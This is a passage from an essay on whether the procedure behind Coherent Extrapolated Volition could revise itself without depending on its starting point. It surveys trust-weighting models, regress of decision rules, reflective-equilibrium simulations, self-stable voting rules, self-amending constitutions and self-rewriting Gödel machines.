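If A has all the weight at first, the weights after one round are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). In the next round, A's weight is 0.8 of its own 0.8, plus 0.2 of B's 0.1 and 0.1 of C's 0.1, for a total of 0.67. If C has all the weight at first, A's weight rises from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.2. After ten rounds, A's weights from these two starts differ by less than 0.02. The weights end at about (0.43, 0.30, 0.26) from any start.

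The designers no longer have to defend their choice of starting weights, but they do have to examine why A leads. If A assigns itself a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the final weights are (0.61, 0.21, 0.18). A's final weight is much higher than before, even though B and C rate A no higher. Self-confidence raises a procedure's final weight in this model, so a procedure that teaches people to doubt their own conclusions will end up with less weight than an equally good one that doesn't.

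The designers could respond by ignoring the weight each procedure gives itself and scaling up the rest. A would then split its weight equally between B and C, B would split its weight equally between A and C, and C would give 0.25 to A and 0.75 to B. The final weights become about (0.28, 0.39, 0.33), so A falls from first place to last. Whether the designers count self-trust or ignore it, the result doesn't depend on the starting point, but they still have to choose between the two methods.

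Complete self-trust has a more drastic effect. Suppose one procedure is a sect that keeps all its weight, and every other procedure gives it 1% of its own weight each round as a courtesy. The others together lose half their weight in 69 rounds, and in the end the sect has all of it. Revision approaches this unique fixed point from every start, but nobody outside the sect would regard the result as a success.

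The final weights again depend on the starting weights if two procedures, A and C, assign all their weight to themselves. Suppose that in each round B passes 0.4 of its current weight to A, keeps 0.4 and passes 0.2 to C. A then receives twice as much from B as C does, until B has no weight left. A start of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) therefore ends at (0.6, 0, 0.4), while a start of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) ends at about (0.73, 0, 0.27). If B also kept all its weight, no weight would move, so every start would be a fixed point. Elga's argument that a fundamental method must be dogmatic about its own correctness points towards this last case.

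The statistician Morris DeGroot published a model of this kind in 1974 to describe how a panel of experts could reach agreement. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed it into a theory of rational consensus in a book of 1981. In these models, people average their opinions instead of passing on weight. Suppose that A, B and C are now three advisers who think an AI should extrapolate people by 10, 20 and 50 years, and that the table shows how much each respects the others' opinions. After one round of averaging, A's opinion is

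0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 15,

while B's is 24 and C's is 37. With further rounds they all approach about 23.5 years.

Lehrer and Wagner thought that people who respect each other's judgment are rationally committed to such averaging, because someone who refuses to change their opinion at all treats the others as if they deserved no weight. Agreement follows if at least one person's opinion eventually reaches everybody, directly or through others. When A and C trust only themselves, nobody's opinion reaches everybody.

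The advisers now agree completely, but the figure they agree on depends on where they started. If each had begun with a figure ten years higher, they would have agreed on 33.5 years. If A had given its own view a weight of 0.9, they would have agreed on about 19 years. Agreement among idealized people therefore doesn't show that they would have reached the same answer from a different starting point.

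### Doubt about rules at every level

Philip Trammell's proof that higher rules eventually agree relies on similar averaging. It concerns someone who, like Anna, is unsure of the rules at every level. Suppose Anna can take a gamble worth 1 or 0 with equal chances. One rule values an option at its expected value. A more cautious rule values it halfway between its expected value and its worst possible value. Anna gives each rule 50% credence, and she is equally divided at every higher level.

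On the first level, the rules give the gamble values of 0.5 and 0.25. On the second level, each rule takes those two numbers as the possible values of the gamble. The expected value is 0.375, and the cautious rule gives 0.3125, which is halfway between 0.375 and 0.25. The third level gives about 0.344 and 0.328. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both numbers approach 1/3. Anna can therefore value the gamble at exactly 1/3 without being certain of any rule on any level.

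If the alternative is a safe option worth 1/3, she should be indifferent, but she could never discover this by checking a few levels, because on every level one rule gives the gamble a value slightly above 1/3 and the other gives it a value slightly below. She needs a proof about the whole series, and Trammell points out that a finite proof exists.

The result holds under several conditions. Anna must consider only a finite number of rules, and each must give an answer in every case. Slight changes in the values a rule is given must change its answer only slightly. The correct way to respond to doubt must be the same on every level. Whenever her rules disagree about the value of an option, its true value for her must lie strictly between the highest and lowest figures they give. All these values must be numbers on one scale. Trammell can drop the requirements about slight changes and about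 sameness across levels, but the hierarchy must then continue past infinitely many levels, into the transfinite.

An earlier case from William MacAskill shows why the common scale matters. Someone gives probability 18/23 to option 2 being better than option 1 by one unit, and 5/23 to its being worse by four units. She also gives probability 18/23 to the rule of maximizing expected value, and 5/23 to a rule that averages square roots instead. Expected value favours option 1 by 2/23, and the square-root rule favours option 2 by 8/23. If she is free to choose a new unit, she can multiply both figures by 23/2, so that expected value favours option 1 by one unit and the square-root rule favours option 2 by four. This is the original problem with the options swapped, and on the next level they swap back. Trammell replies that she isn't free to choose a new unit on each level, and that a rule whose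 recommendation depends on the choice of unit is incoherent to begin with.

A stubborn rule causes more trouble. Suppose Anna gives 99% to expected value and 1% to a rule that values each option by its worst possible outcome. She can take a gamble that has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, or a safe option worth 0.0001. Almost everyone would take the gamble. But the stubborn rule values it at 0 on every level, and the expected value rule averages in that zero each time, so its figure for the gamble falls from 0.99 to 0.99² and then 0.99³. After 917 levels it is below 0.0001, and Anna ends up preferring the safe option. Trammell calls such rules infectious, and the arithmetic is the same as for the sect that receives 1% in each round.

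If she also assigns some probability to a rule based only on the best possible outcome, one rule gives 0 and another gives 1 at every level, so the range never narrows. Trammell admits that he can't fully rule out stubborn rules, but he finds some comfort in the fact that the range still shrinks to a point if levels without them keep turning up.

Even when every condition of the result holds, each person reaches a definite answer, but people who start with different confidence in the rules can reach different answers. If Anna had started with 75% confidence in expected value instead of 50%, she would have ended up valuing the gamble at 0.4 and preferring it to the safe option.

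### Computers that imitate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller investigated whether letting candidates weigh one another could remove an arbitrary starting choice. His candidates are universal computers, which can run any program given suitable instructions. Computer scientists measure the complexity of a string of zeros and ones by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and its probability by how likely a computer is to produce it from random input. Both measures depend on which computer they use.

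Müller gives the example of a string recorded from a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal computer almost certainly has no short program for it, and produces it from random input with a probability of around 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A second computer could be built to print this string when the input is 0 and to behave like the ordinary computer when the input begins with 1. It is also universal, but it produces the string from random input more than half the time. The theory gives no grounds for preferring the first computer, though most people would call the second unnatural.

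Müller hoped to find such grounds in how easily computers imitate each other. The unnatural computer needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the unnatural one. He therefore imagined feeding random bits to a computer so that it imitates another, which then imitates another, and asked how often each computer would appear in the long run. These frequencies would have been like the final weights of A, B and C, and nobody would have had to choose a first computer.

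He proved that no such stable frequencies exist for the set of all universal computers. His proof constructs an endless chain in which the first computer leads on to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The probability of following the chain forever is at least

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

So the process has at least a 29% chance of never returning to the first computer. The probability of finding it at any particular computer shrinks to zero over time. This couldn't happen with A, B and C, because the weight is always divided among just those three.

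Idealization could involve a similar chain. The Fred who has studied for ten years chose ten years again, but he might have wanted eleven, and the Fred with eleven years might have wanted twelve. If this pattern continued, every recommendation would be sensible, but there would be no fixed point.

Some restricted sets of computers do have stable frequencies. In one of Müller's examples, the designer picks a short string that sends any computer in the set back to a particular universal computer whenever it appears in the input. The process therefore keeps returning to that computer, but the frequencies depend on her choice of string and computer. Müller also proved that no restricted set is the natural choice, since systematically renaming the outputs of all its computers produces another set that works equally well.

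He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence must fail. His theorems cover only his own process, and the wider conclusion rests on an argument about names. Someone who uses strings to describe the particles in a box of gas has to choose a code, and no code is the correct one. The argument doesn't carry over fully to idealization, because Fred isn't indifferent between a university and a potted plant and can give reasons for his preference. But designers who want procedures to weigh one another would still need a list of candidates, and how they restricted that list could easily determine the result.

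### Learning at every level

A designer might try to avoid choosing a starting procedure by having the AI learn that too. In *Normativity*, the sequel to his research agenda *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski (2020) observes that what a person should do depends on her goals, her beliefs and the right way to combine them. A reasonable person can doubt how to use any supposedly complete list of such inputs, and that doubt introduces another level. Most proposals for teaching values to machines stop at some level and fix the rest, for example by treating people's choices as the measure of their values. Demski wants the machine to learn at all levels at once and stay uncertain at each.

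People could then correct the machine wherever they notice a mistake. Suppose it learns from Fred that his hatred of Steve shouldn't count because he is ashamed of it, and concludes that nobody's feelings should count if they are ashamed of them. It would then ignore the compassion of the soldier who is ashamed of pitying his prisoners. People could correct the machine about the soldier, about shame in general, or about how quickly it generalizes from one case. The last correction might also help with cases that have nothing to do with shame. In CEV as Yudkowsky described it, the designers' main chance to correct such mistakes comes before the first round.

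In a comment on the post, a reader, Bunthut, objected that the proposal can't revise everything because it needs a formal system with assumptions in which to define its fixed point. Bunthut added that if it could revise everything, only the laws of physics would limit where it ended up. Demski replied by comparing his learner to a programmable computer, whose fixed hardware puts very few limits on the programs it can run. He contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program as a hypothesis. It can learn almost anything, but it can never learn to stop using Bayes' rule to decide between hypotheses. Demski wants a learner that could change even how it selects hypotheses, while still resting on some rigid system.

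This seems a fair description of what is possible, but it leaves open whether different learners would end up in the same place. Two learners with the same flexible hardware could begin with different habits of generalization. From the same lesson about Fred, one might learn something about hatred and the other something about shame. More teaching would probably bring them closer, and a person who saw them disagree could explain what she had meant. But nobody has shown that their differences would always shrink, and if people are themselves undecided on a question, there may be no further lesson to give.

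Demski thinks people can stop teaching the machine when its uncertainty is close enough to their own that the difference no longer matters to them. By then, the machine should have learned enough about how people reason to continue upwards without them. He grants that it isn't clear what it would mean for the two uncertainties to match, since that depends on what it means for humans to have a particular philosophical taste, which nobody can yet define. He has replaced the question of whether revision reaches the right fixed point with the question of whether people and machine have become similar enough, which people can at least investigate as they go along.

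### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

How often different starting points lead to the same result is partly an empirical question, and philosophers have begun to study it with computer simulations. In the model by Beisbart and colleagues, a topic consists of a small number of sentences and their negations, with arguments that connect them. A simulated person begins by accepting some of these sentences, which are her commitments. She then looks for a theory, a set of principles that implies as many of her commitments as possible. She changes her commitments to fit the theory better, looks for a better theory, and repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor her commitments change.

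The model scores each combination of theory and commitments by a weighted sum of three things: how well the two agree, how much the theory implies with how few principles, and how closely the commitments resemble the initial ones.

No revision lowers the total score and there are only finitely many combinations, so the person can't cycle between them, and every run ends at a fixed point. That fixed point may not be the best combination available, because she changes only the theory or only the commitments at each step. When Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of starting commitments, 95% of the fixed points had the highest possible score. When they used only four sets and varied the weights 500 times, 88% did.

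One of their examples shows how uniqueness can fail. Two principles contradict each other, because the first implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6, while the second implies sentences 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. Someone who starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 has equally good reasons to adopt either principle. The program breaks the tie at random, so the same person with the same commitments can end up with incompatible theories. If she had rejected sentence 6 at the start, only the first principle would have remained an option.

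In 2023 the philosopher Andreas Freivogel used the model to measure how common this is. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each about seven sentences, and ran the model on each set from two different starting points. He focused on full equilibria, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies all the person's commitments and nothing else.

| What Freivogel counted | Result |
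|---|---|
| Starts that led to at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 |
| Of these, starts that led to only one | 10,440 (77%) |
| Pairs in which both starts led to exactly one | 2,444 of 13,000 |
| Of these, pairs that reached the same one | 648 (27%) |

One person revising alone could therefore usually reach only one endpoint, but two people who started differently usually reached different ones. The 27% may be too high, because Freivogel spread his pairs evenly from very similar to very different and so included more near-identical starts than random pairing would have produced.

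Revision did make people's views easier to combine. At first, 7% of the pairs he compared could have merged their commitments without contradiction, and at the end 31% could. But 17% of the pairs that were compatible at the start became incompatible, because each person found a simple theory for her own views and the two theories clashed.

Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible starts on each of 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, about 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, and they ended at only 22 different ones, so revision removed most of the variety. But in all 30 sets, each of the seven sentences was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in at least one other. A person could therefore have reached either verdict on any of them by starting from suitable commitments.

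He attributes much of the agreement to the preference for theories that imply a lot with few principles. The number of pairs that ended with compatible views fell when he gave this preference less weight and rose when he gave it more. Here too, the outcome depends less on the starting point only because it depends more on the rule for revising. A designer could bring people's endpoints closer together by making the procedure favour simplicity more strongly, but she would then have to answer Carlsmith's objection to favouring simple principles in ethics.

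The opposite complaint is that reflective equilibrium is too conservative and merely tidies up what people already thought. Beisbart and colleagues point out that this also depends on the weights, specifically on how much weight the model gives to staying close to the initial commitments. Freivogel has since returned to the subject in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (2024), and Freivogel and Cacean test the model further in a technical report, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024).

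Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several views on the same subject, but not just any view. This is reasonable for a theory of justification, because two people can disagree and both be justified. It helps designers of CEV less, because an AI that finds 22 justified successors to its current procedure still has to run one of them or combine them somehow.

Idealized people might accept the same next procedure for different reasons, even while disagreeing about much else. Rawls similarly hoped that citizens with different moral outlooks could each find reasons in their own outlook to accept the same principles of justice, and Lohse (2024) simulates this idea in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*. But Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly difficult to get a whole community to settle on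 even a small number of equilibria, even though each member in their model was certain to reach one and they tried many constraints on how members deliberate.

All these models are much simpler than real reflection. Freivogel's sentences have no content, and he notes that a realistic philosophical topic would involve more than a hundred sentences, with many more opportunities for ties. His simulated people also never hear what anyone else has concluded. Real people might reconsider if they learned that they had reached opposite views, and Yudkowsky wanted CEV to extrapolate people together partly so that they could influence each other. But this influence wouldn't necessarily make the starting point matter less. When each person adopted the majority view among three others, the group became unanimous, but it reached opposite conclusions depending on whether initial support was 45% or 55%.

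## Groups that choose the rule by which they choose

CEV extrapolates the wishes of a whole population, and idealized people may still disagree about how to revise CEV. The AI therefore needs a rule for combining their wishes before they can tell it which rule to use. Economists have studied the same problem in groups that vote on their own voting rules.

### Nine voters and two thresholds

Suppose nine people need a rule for changing their rules. Six want a change to pass with five votes, and three want it to require seven. The threshold in force also applies to votes on the threshold itself. If the group starts at five, it stays there because only three members want to raise the threshold. If it starts at seven, it also stays there, because the six who prefer five are one vote short. As in the ten-member club, the outcome depends on the starting rule, even though two thirds of the group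 prefer five.

More thought will end the deadlock only if it changes somebody's mind, and the two sides may already understand each other perfectly. The group also can't move gradually, as it could if members passed each other shares of trust, because six votes have no effect when the threshold is seven. The six might still get the one vote they need by promising to keep the seven-vote requirement for something that one of the three especially cares about, such as expelling a member. That works only if the group can settle several questions in a single deal.

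Whether a requirement to compromise is as hard to remove as Yudkowsky feared depends on what compromise means. If it means that each side has to consent, a minority can keep the requirement in place, as the three voters keep the threshold at seven. But if it means splitting the difference, compromise can undo itself. Suppose the nine settle a share x of their disputes by averaging what members want, and the rest by majority vote. Six members want x to be 0 and three want it to be 1, so the average wish is 1/3 and the majority's wish is 0. If the group weights the two methods by their current shares when it chooses the next x, then

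next share = x × 1/3 + (1 − x) × 0 = x/3.

Averaging's share falls from 1 to 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27, so after three rounds majority voting has almost replaced it. Yudkowsky evidently had the first meaning in mind, since he wanted to avoid an initial procedure that would need "unrealistic unanimity" to improve its own rules.

### From a collective procedure to an individual one

Yudkowsky also claims that a collective procedure can turn into an individual one but not the reverse, which he calls "a one-way hatch". If idealized humanity decides that he was wrong to subject infants to the wishes of the majority, he expects the majority to correct his mistake "with no harm done".

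The first half of the claim holds for the nine voters only if the threshold is low enough. At a threshold of five, any five of them can vote to give each member sole control of her own affairs, but at a threshold of seven, even six cannot.

Going back is harder, because nobody can vote away another member's control, so all nine have to agree. If each of them wishes to pool her control provided that the others do too, a procedure that grants individual wishes should grant these as well. But it must be able to recognize conditional wishes and carry them out together. Yudkowsky's objection is that if the designers left that ability out, separate individuals would have no way to add it. Eight willing members could still pool their control without the ninth, but that wouldn't help with infants, who can't agree to anything. Among billions of people, somebody will almost certainly refuse, so in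 practice Yudkowsky is nearly right that there is no way back.

His confidence that the majority will correct the opposite mistake seems less justified. Suppose libertarians are right that a majority has no right to decide for infants. If the majority disagrees, it will go on deciding for them, and the collective procedure gives it no reason to stop.

### Which rules survive their own vote

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, explain why people might prefer different thresholds. In their model, a group will later vote on whether to change the status quo. Beforehand, each member knows only how likely she and each of the others are to favour the change. She gets 1 if her side wins and 0 if it loses. A voting rule is the number of votes, s, that a change needs to pass. The rule is self-stable if, for every other possible number, fewer than s members would prefer that number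 to s.

In one of their examples, a group has ten members. Four are cautious and have a 1% chance of favouring the change, while the other six have a 99% chance. One of the six can find her ideal threshold by asking how likely she is to be among the supporters, given how many there are. If exactly four people support the change, they are almost certainly all from the six. Her chance of being one of them is nearly 2/3, so she would want the change to pass. If exactly three people support it, her chance is slightly below 1/2, so she would want it to fail. Her ideal threshold is therefore four, while a cautious member's is eight.

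Thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable in this group, because the six don't have the votes to lower them. Simple majority, which takes six votes, is not self-stable, because the six can lower it to four. But they would regret doing so, since the four cautious members could then raise it to eight, their favourite, and the six couldn't lower it again. Barberà and Jackson don't model how a group gets from one rule to another, but this is what would happen if members simply voted for what they preferred at each step. If the six looked ahead, they would lower the threshold only to five, which the other four couldn't overturn. Idealized people with good foresight might similarly settle on a procedure that none of them thinks best.

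Another example has sixteen members, five of them cautious, with the same probabilities as before. The self-stable thresholds are six, twelve, thirteen and fourteen. A group that starts at simple majority (nine votes) will move down to six, while a group that starts at twelve will stay there. If the threshold is five, everyone would rather have six, but the five cautious members can also raise it to fourteen on their own, so the result depends on which proposal comes first.

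Some groups have no self-stable rule. In a group of five, suppose three members have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, one has a 3/8 chance and one has a 3/16 chance. Their ideal thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The last two members can raise the threshold from 2 to 3, and the first three can then lower it back to 2.

If all members are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is self-stable, and in a group with an odd number of members it is the only rule that is. This holds even if they are all very cautious, because when members are alike and the group splits, each is more likely to be on the larger side and so wants that side to win. A group with exactly two types of member has at least one self-stable rule, though it need not be simple majority.

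Barberà and Jackson also consider constitutions with two thresholds, s for ordinary decisions and S for changing s. They prove that one such constitution, with simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable in any group, because someone will always object to raising the threshold and someone to lowering it. This shows only that the constitution would last, and they say they aren't trying to show which constitutions are better. A designer who gave CEV this constitution would make her first rule very stable and any mistake in it very hard to correct. Members never vote on S in this model, so the designer would have to choose it too.

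California once had the opposite arrangement. School bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of them approved a measure that lowered it to 55%, a larger share than the measure itself received.

### Rules that choose themselves over every rival

In all these examples the current rule has an advantage, because it stays in force unless enough people agree on a replacement. Koray's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000) studies a test without that advantage. A social choice function is a rule that picks an option for a group based on how its members rank the options. It is self-selective if it picks itself when the group uses it to choose among rules. People judge rules by their results, so anyone who prefers candidate a to candidate b also prefers a rule that elects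 a to one that elects b.

Plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first-place votes, can fail this test. Suppose four voters rank the candidates a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, b, a. Plurality elects a. A run-off eliminates c, transfers c's two votes to b, and elects b by five to four. If the group uses plurality to choose between the two rules, the five voters who prefer b to a will vote for the run-off, and it will win.

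Koray proved that a unanimous and neutral rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. A unanimous rule picks an option whenever everybody ranks it first. A neutral rule treats all options alike. A universally self-selective rule chooses itself over every finite set of rival rules, for every combination of rankings. A dictatorship does this because no rival rule can give the dictator a better option than the favourite she already gets. For other rules, Koray connects self-selection to two conditions from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. If everyone prefers a to b, the group must too, and its ranking of a and b must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow had shown that with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet both conditions.

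The theorem implies that each neutral and unanimous democratic rule will reject itself for some combination of rankings and rivals, not that democratic rules usually do so. A designer of CEV who insisted on self-selection in every possible case would have to appoint a dictator, so she shouldn't abandon a procedure just because it could fail in some case. The theorem doesn't apply to the nine voters, whose rule isn't neutral because it favours the threshold already in force.

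One way to weaken the test is to limit the rivals. A later paper, *Self-selective social choice functions*, considers a constitution that rules out inefficient rules, roughly those that can pick one option when everybody prefers another. Few people would object to that exclusion, but designers who excluded more contentious rivals would be deciding which procedures people may prefer to the current one.

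### When the choice of rule stops mattering

Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita have a more encouraging result about the regress of choosing rules. They imagine a large group that hasn't settled on a voting rule but has agreed to consider three, each of which gives candidates points for their places in voters' rankings. With three candidates, plurality gives 1 point for first place only. The Borda count gives 1 for first place and 1/2 for second. Anti-plurality gives 1 for first or second place, so it elects the candidate with the fewest last places.

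In their example, ten voters rank the candidates a, b, c, and four rank them b, c, a.

| Rule | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 10 | 4 | 0 | a |
| Borda count | 10 | 9 | 2 | a |
| Anti-plurality | 10 | 14 | 4 | b |

The group then votes on which rule to use. The ten prefer the two rules that elect a. Suppose that four of them rank plurality first and the Borda count second, while the other six do the reverse. The remaining four voters rank anti-plurality first and plurality second. Plurality selects the Borda count, and the other two rules select plurality. No rule selects itself, but the group elects a whichever of the three it uses to choose the rule, so it has no reason to vote on how to make that choice.

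Suzuki and Horita call this "regress convergence". They proved that in a very large group it almost always occurs unless the three rules initially elect three different candidates. When they do, every voter ranks the rules exactly as she ranks their winners, so each rule selects itself at this level and every higher one.

How often this deadlock arises depends on people's preferences. If each voter is independently equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, the regress converges 98.2% of the time. If every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, it converges 98.8% of the time. Under the first assumption, the three rules initially disagree about 46.5% of the time, so only about 4% of disagreements end in deadlock.

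Voters are often indifferent between two rules because both elect the same candidate. The basic result is only that some way of ordering such rules leads to convergence, so different orderings might lead to different winners. Suzuki and Horita exclude this possibility by assuming that voters judge a rule that produces a tie by the average value of the tied candidates.

When the regress converges, the winner is the same whichever of the three rules designers start with, and CEV needs this kind of independence from the starting point. But designers first have to agree on the three rules, and the same three have to be available at every level. Real preferences also aren't random. The nine voters remain deadlocked however many levels they go up, because using either the five-vote rule or the seven-vote rule to choose a rule always leaves that rule in place.

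### What designers settle before they ask anyone

Before any of these votes can take place, someone has to decide who votes and what counts as a vote. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who want an AI to follow society's views must decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Society can reconsider all three later, but how it does so depends on how the designers set up the process. In the United States and other countries, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. The designers therefore can't just leave these decisions to the AI.

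No vote can settle who votes in it. Suppose three outsiders want to join the nine voters, and four of the nine would admit them while five would not. If only the nine vote, the outsiders lose five to four. If all twelve vote, they win seven to five. Either electorate would vote to stay as it is, so somebody has to choose the electorate before the vote. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum adds that people could also bias the result by changing the society whose values the AI aggregates, for example through fertility policy or genocide.

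Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how people value future gains and losses. The discount rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. The studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but he attributes much of the variation to how they measured people's preferences. Idealized views also depend on the method used to reach them. Yudkowsky hoped that growing up together would make people nicer, but Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people who worked largely alone.

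Aggregation is difficult even with three voters and three options. Suppose the first voter prefers A to B to C, the second prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. Then a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, C wins when they start with A and B, A wins when they start with B and C, and B wins when they start with A and C.

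Taking account of how strongly people feel, as Yudkowsky suggested, could break the circle, but the AI would then have to compare how strongly different people feel. Baum points out that some people refuse to trade certain values for anything else. One person may want an absolute ban on excessive pollution, while another thinks nobody should ever restrict how people drive. An AI that tried to measure the strength of these views might find both are infinite.

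He concludes that designers who follow society's views still have to make ethical choices, and that this weakens the case for following those views. This is a good reply to designers who hoped to avoid ethics. But some first choices are much easier to undo than others. An all-male electorate could vote to admit women, whereas the six voters who want a five-vote threshold can't get one if the group starts with a threshold of seven. A designer who gives everyone a say and keeps the threshold low still makes an ethical choice, but leaves more room for correction than one who programs in a fixed moral theory.

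### A constitution that amends its own amendment clause

Even a group with enough votes to change its rule for making changes faces a puzzle about where the new rule gets its authority. The Danish jurist Alf Ross set it out in 1969. Suppose one of the three voters who wanted seven changes her mind, and the nine lower the threshold to five by seven votes to two. On Ross's view, the amendment relies on an argument:

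1. A change to the rules is valid if and only if at least seven members vote for it.
2. Seven members voted for the five-vote rule.
3. So the five-vote rule is valid, which means that a change is valid if and only if at least five members vote for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, because the two give different results for a change with six votes. A valid argument from consistent premises can't have a conclusion that contradicts one of them. Ross therefore thought that an amendment clause could not authorize its own replacement.

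The philosopher Peter Suber explains in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* why the two rules can conflict even though they apply at different times. The five-vote rule gets its authority from the seven-vote rule, so the argument for the new rule has to use the old one as a premise, even if the group never follows it again. Ross's solution was an unwritten rule behind the written one, roughly that people should obey the current authority until it names a successor, and then obey the successor. Suber calls this an "invisible, immutable amendment clause".

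Suber thinks Ross is wrong to assume that law changes only by valid inference. Forty-seven American states have amended the amendment clauses of their constitutions, many of them more than once, and no court has struck down such an amendment. Suber grants that none of the obvious solutions resolves the contradiction, but he concludes that law can tolerate it because law is what people accept as law, not a logical system.

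He also borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that applies to Yudkowsky's one-way hatch. A "self-embracing" power to amend can permanently limit or abolish itself, while a "continuing" power can do anything except that. The nine voters need a self-embracing power to give each member permanent control of her own affairs. With a continuing power, they could take that control back in a later vote. Voters with a self-embracing power can use it to make the power continuing, but they can't then reverse the change, so this choice is also a one-way hatch.

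An AI can replace its own procedure without Ross's contradiction, since overwriting a program is an event and not an inference. The puzzle returns when someone defends the new procedure by saying that the old one authorized it. Suppose idealized people use P(0) to adopt P(1), and P(1) implies that P(0) counted the wrong people. The defence of P(1) then depends on a procedure that is wrong if P(1) is right. Suber's answer for constitutions is that people accept the new rule, and in the American states, citizens and courts had the chance to refuse it. CEV, as Yudkowsky described it, runs the new procedure because idealized people chose it, whether or not anyone alive accepts it.

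## What a self-revising system leaves fixed

Computer scientists have designed programs that modify themselves, and some of these designs are meant to let every part of the program be revised. Overwriting a program raises no puzzle about legal authority, but something has to do the overwriting, and something has to determine that the new program is better. These programs are much simpler than idealized people, so it is easier to see what they leave fixed.

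### Rewriting by proof

The most thorough design is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines* as a program with two parts that run side by side. One part works on the machine's task. The other searches for a proof that some rewrite of the program, which may replace either part, would be useful. The machine can't make a change until it has found such a proof.

"Useful" here means scoring higher on a utility function, a formula that gives a number to the machine's expected future. The designers supply the first utility function, along with axioms about the hardware, the environment and the initial program. Before a rewrite, the machine has to prove roughly that

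utility of switching now > utility of keeping the present program and searching on.

Suppose the utility function counts paperclips, and the present program would make 1,000 of them, including any gains from improvements it would find later. A faster version would make 1,200, minus the 50 lost while installing it. The machine may switch if it can prove that switching would yield 1,150 rather than 1,000. If further searching would soon lead to a version that would make 1,300, the present program's expected total would already be about that high, and the machine couldn't prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber proves that, given the utility function and assuming the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative.

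The same test applies to the utility function. The machine will normally refuse to switch from a utility function that counts paperclips to one that counts staples, as Gandhi refuses his pill, because it would then make fewer paperclips. But suppose a collector promises 2,000 paperclips to any machine that makes the switch permanently. The machine could prove that the change is worthwhile and make it. Schmidhuber allows such changes as long as the new values are provably better according to the old ones, so no utility function is permanent. After the switch, the machine judges all further rewrites by the staple function.

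The machine can even delete its proof searcher. In Schmidhuber's example, it gets the most reward by repeating one pleasant action as fast as possible, so searching for improvements wastes time. The machine then ends self-revision for good because doing so is best by the values it has at the time.

The machine can revise all its software, but its hardware follows a fixed rule for turning each state of the memory into the next and reserves a few parts of the memory, such as the clock. In practice, the need for proof restricts the machine more. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. Without a proof, the present program stays in place, as the seven-vote threshold did for the nine voters.

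### The interpreter at the top

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber later worked on building such a machine, and described the difficulties in a chapter of Wang and Goertzel's collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They point out that it isn't obvious what counts as a change to a running program, or even what a running program looks like. Their formula for utility separates the machine's evaluating state from the state it evaluates. The evaluated state may contain a different utility function, but the function stored in the evaluating state does the scoring.

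A program in many programming languages needs another program, called an interpreter, to read and carry out its instructions. To revise how it runs, the program has to change the interpreter, which may need an interpreter of its own. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, credits Steunebrink and Schmidhuber with observing that anyone who actually builds a Gödel machine must either let evaluators evaluate one another without end or declare something fixed. This is much like the regress of idealization, with interpreters in place of procedures.

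Steunebrink described the choice a little differently in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). Some programming languages have a reflective tower, in which each interpreter runs the one below it. The tower is infinite in theory, but he says that in practice it "must have a top", an interpreter whose internal state no program can inspect. If there were always another level to inspect, he argues, the rules by which the whole machine operates would be circular or have no foundation.

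Steunebrink's own system, Sleight, has only one interpreter, which keeps a stack of saved states. When a program moves up a level, the interpreter takes a state off the stack and continues from there, and when a program moves down, it puts the current state on the stack. This imitates a tower of interpreters without nesting any, and Steunebrink calls it a "reflective bungalow".

The bungalow avoids the regress but still has a fixed part, the interpreter. A Sleight program can inspect and change its own source code and the interpreter's record of what it is doing. Steunebrink says the program can easily cripple itself but can't crash the interpreter.

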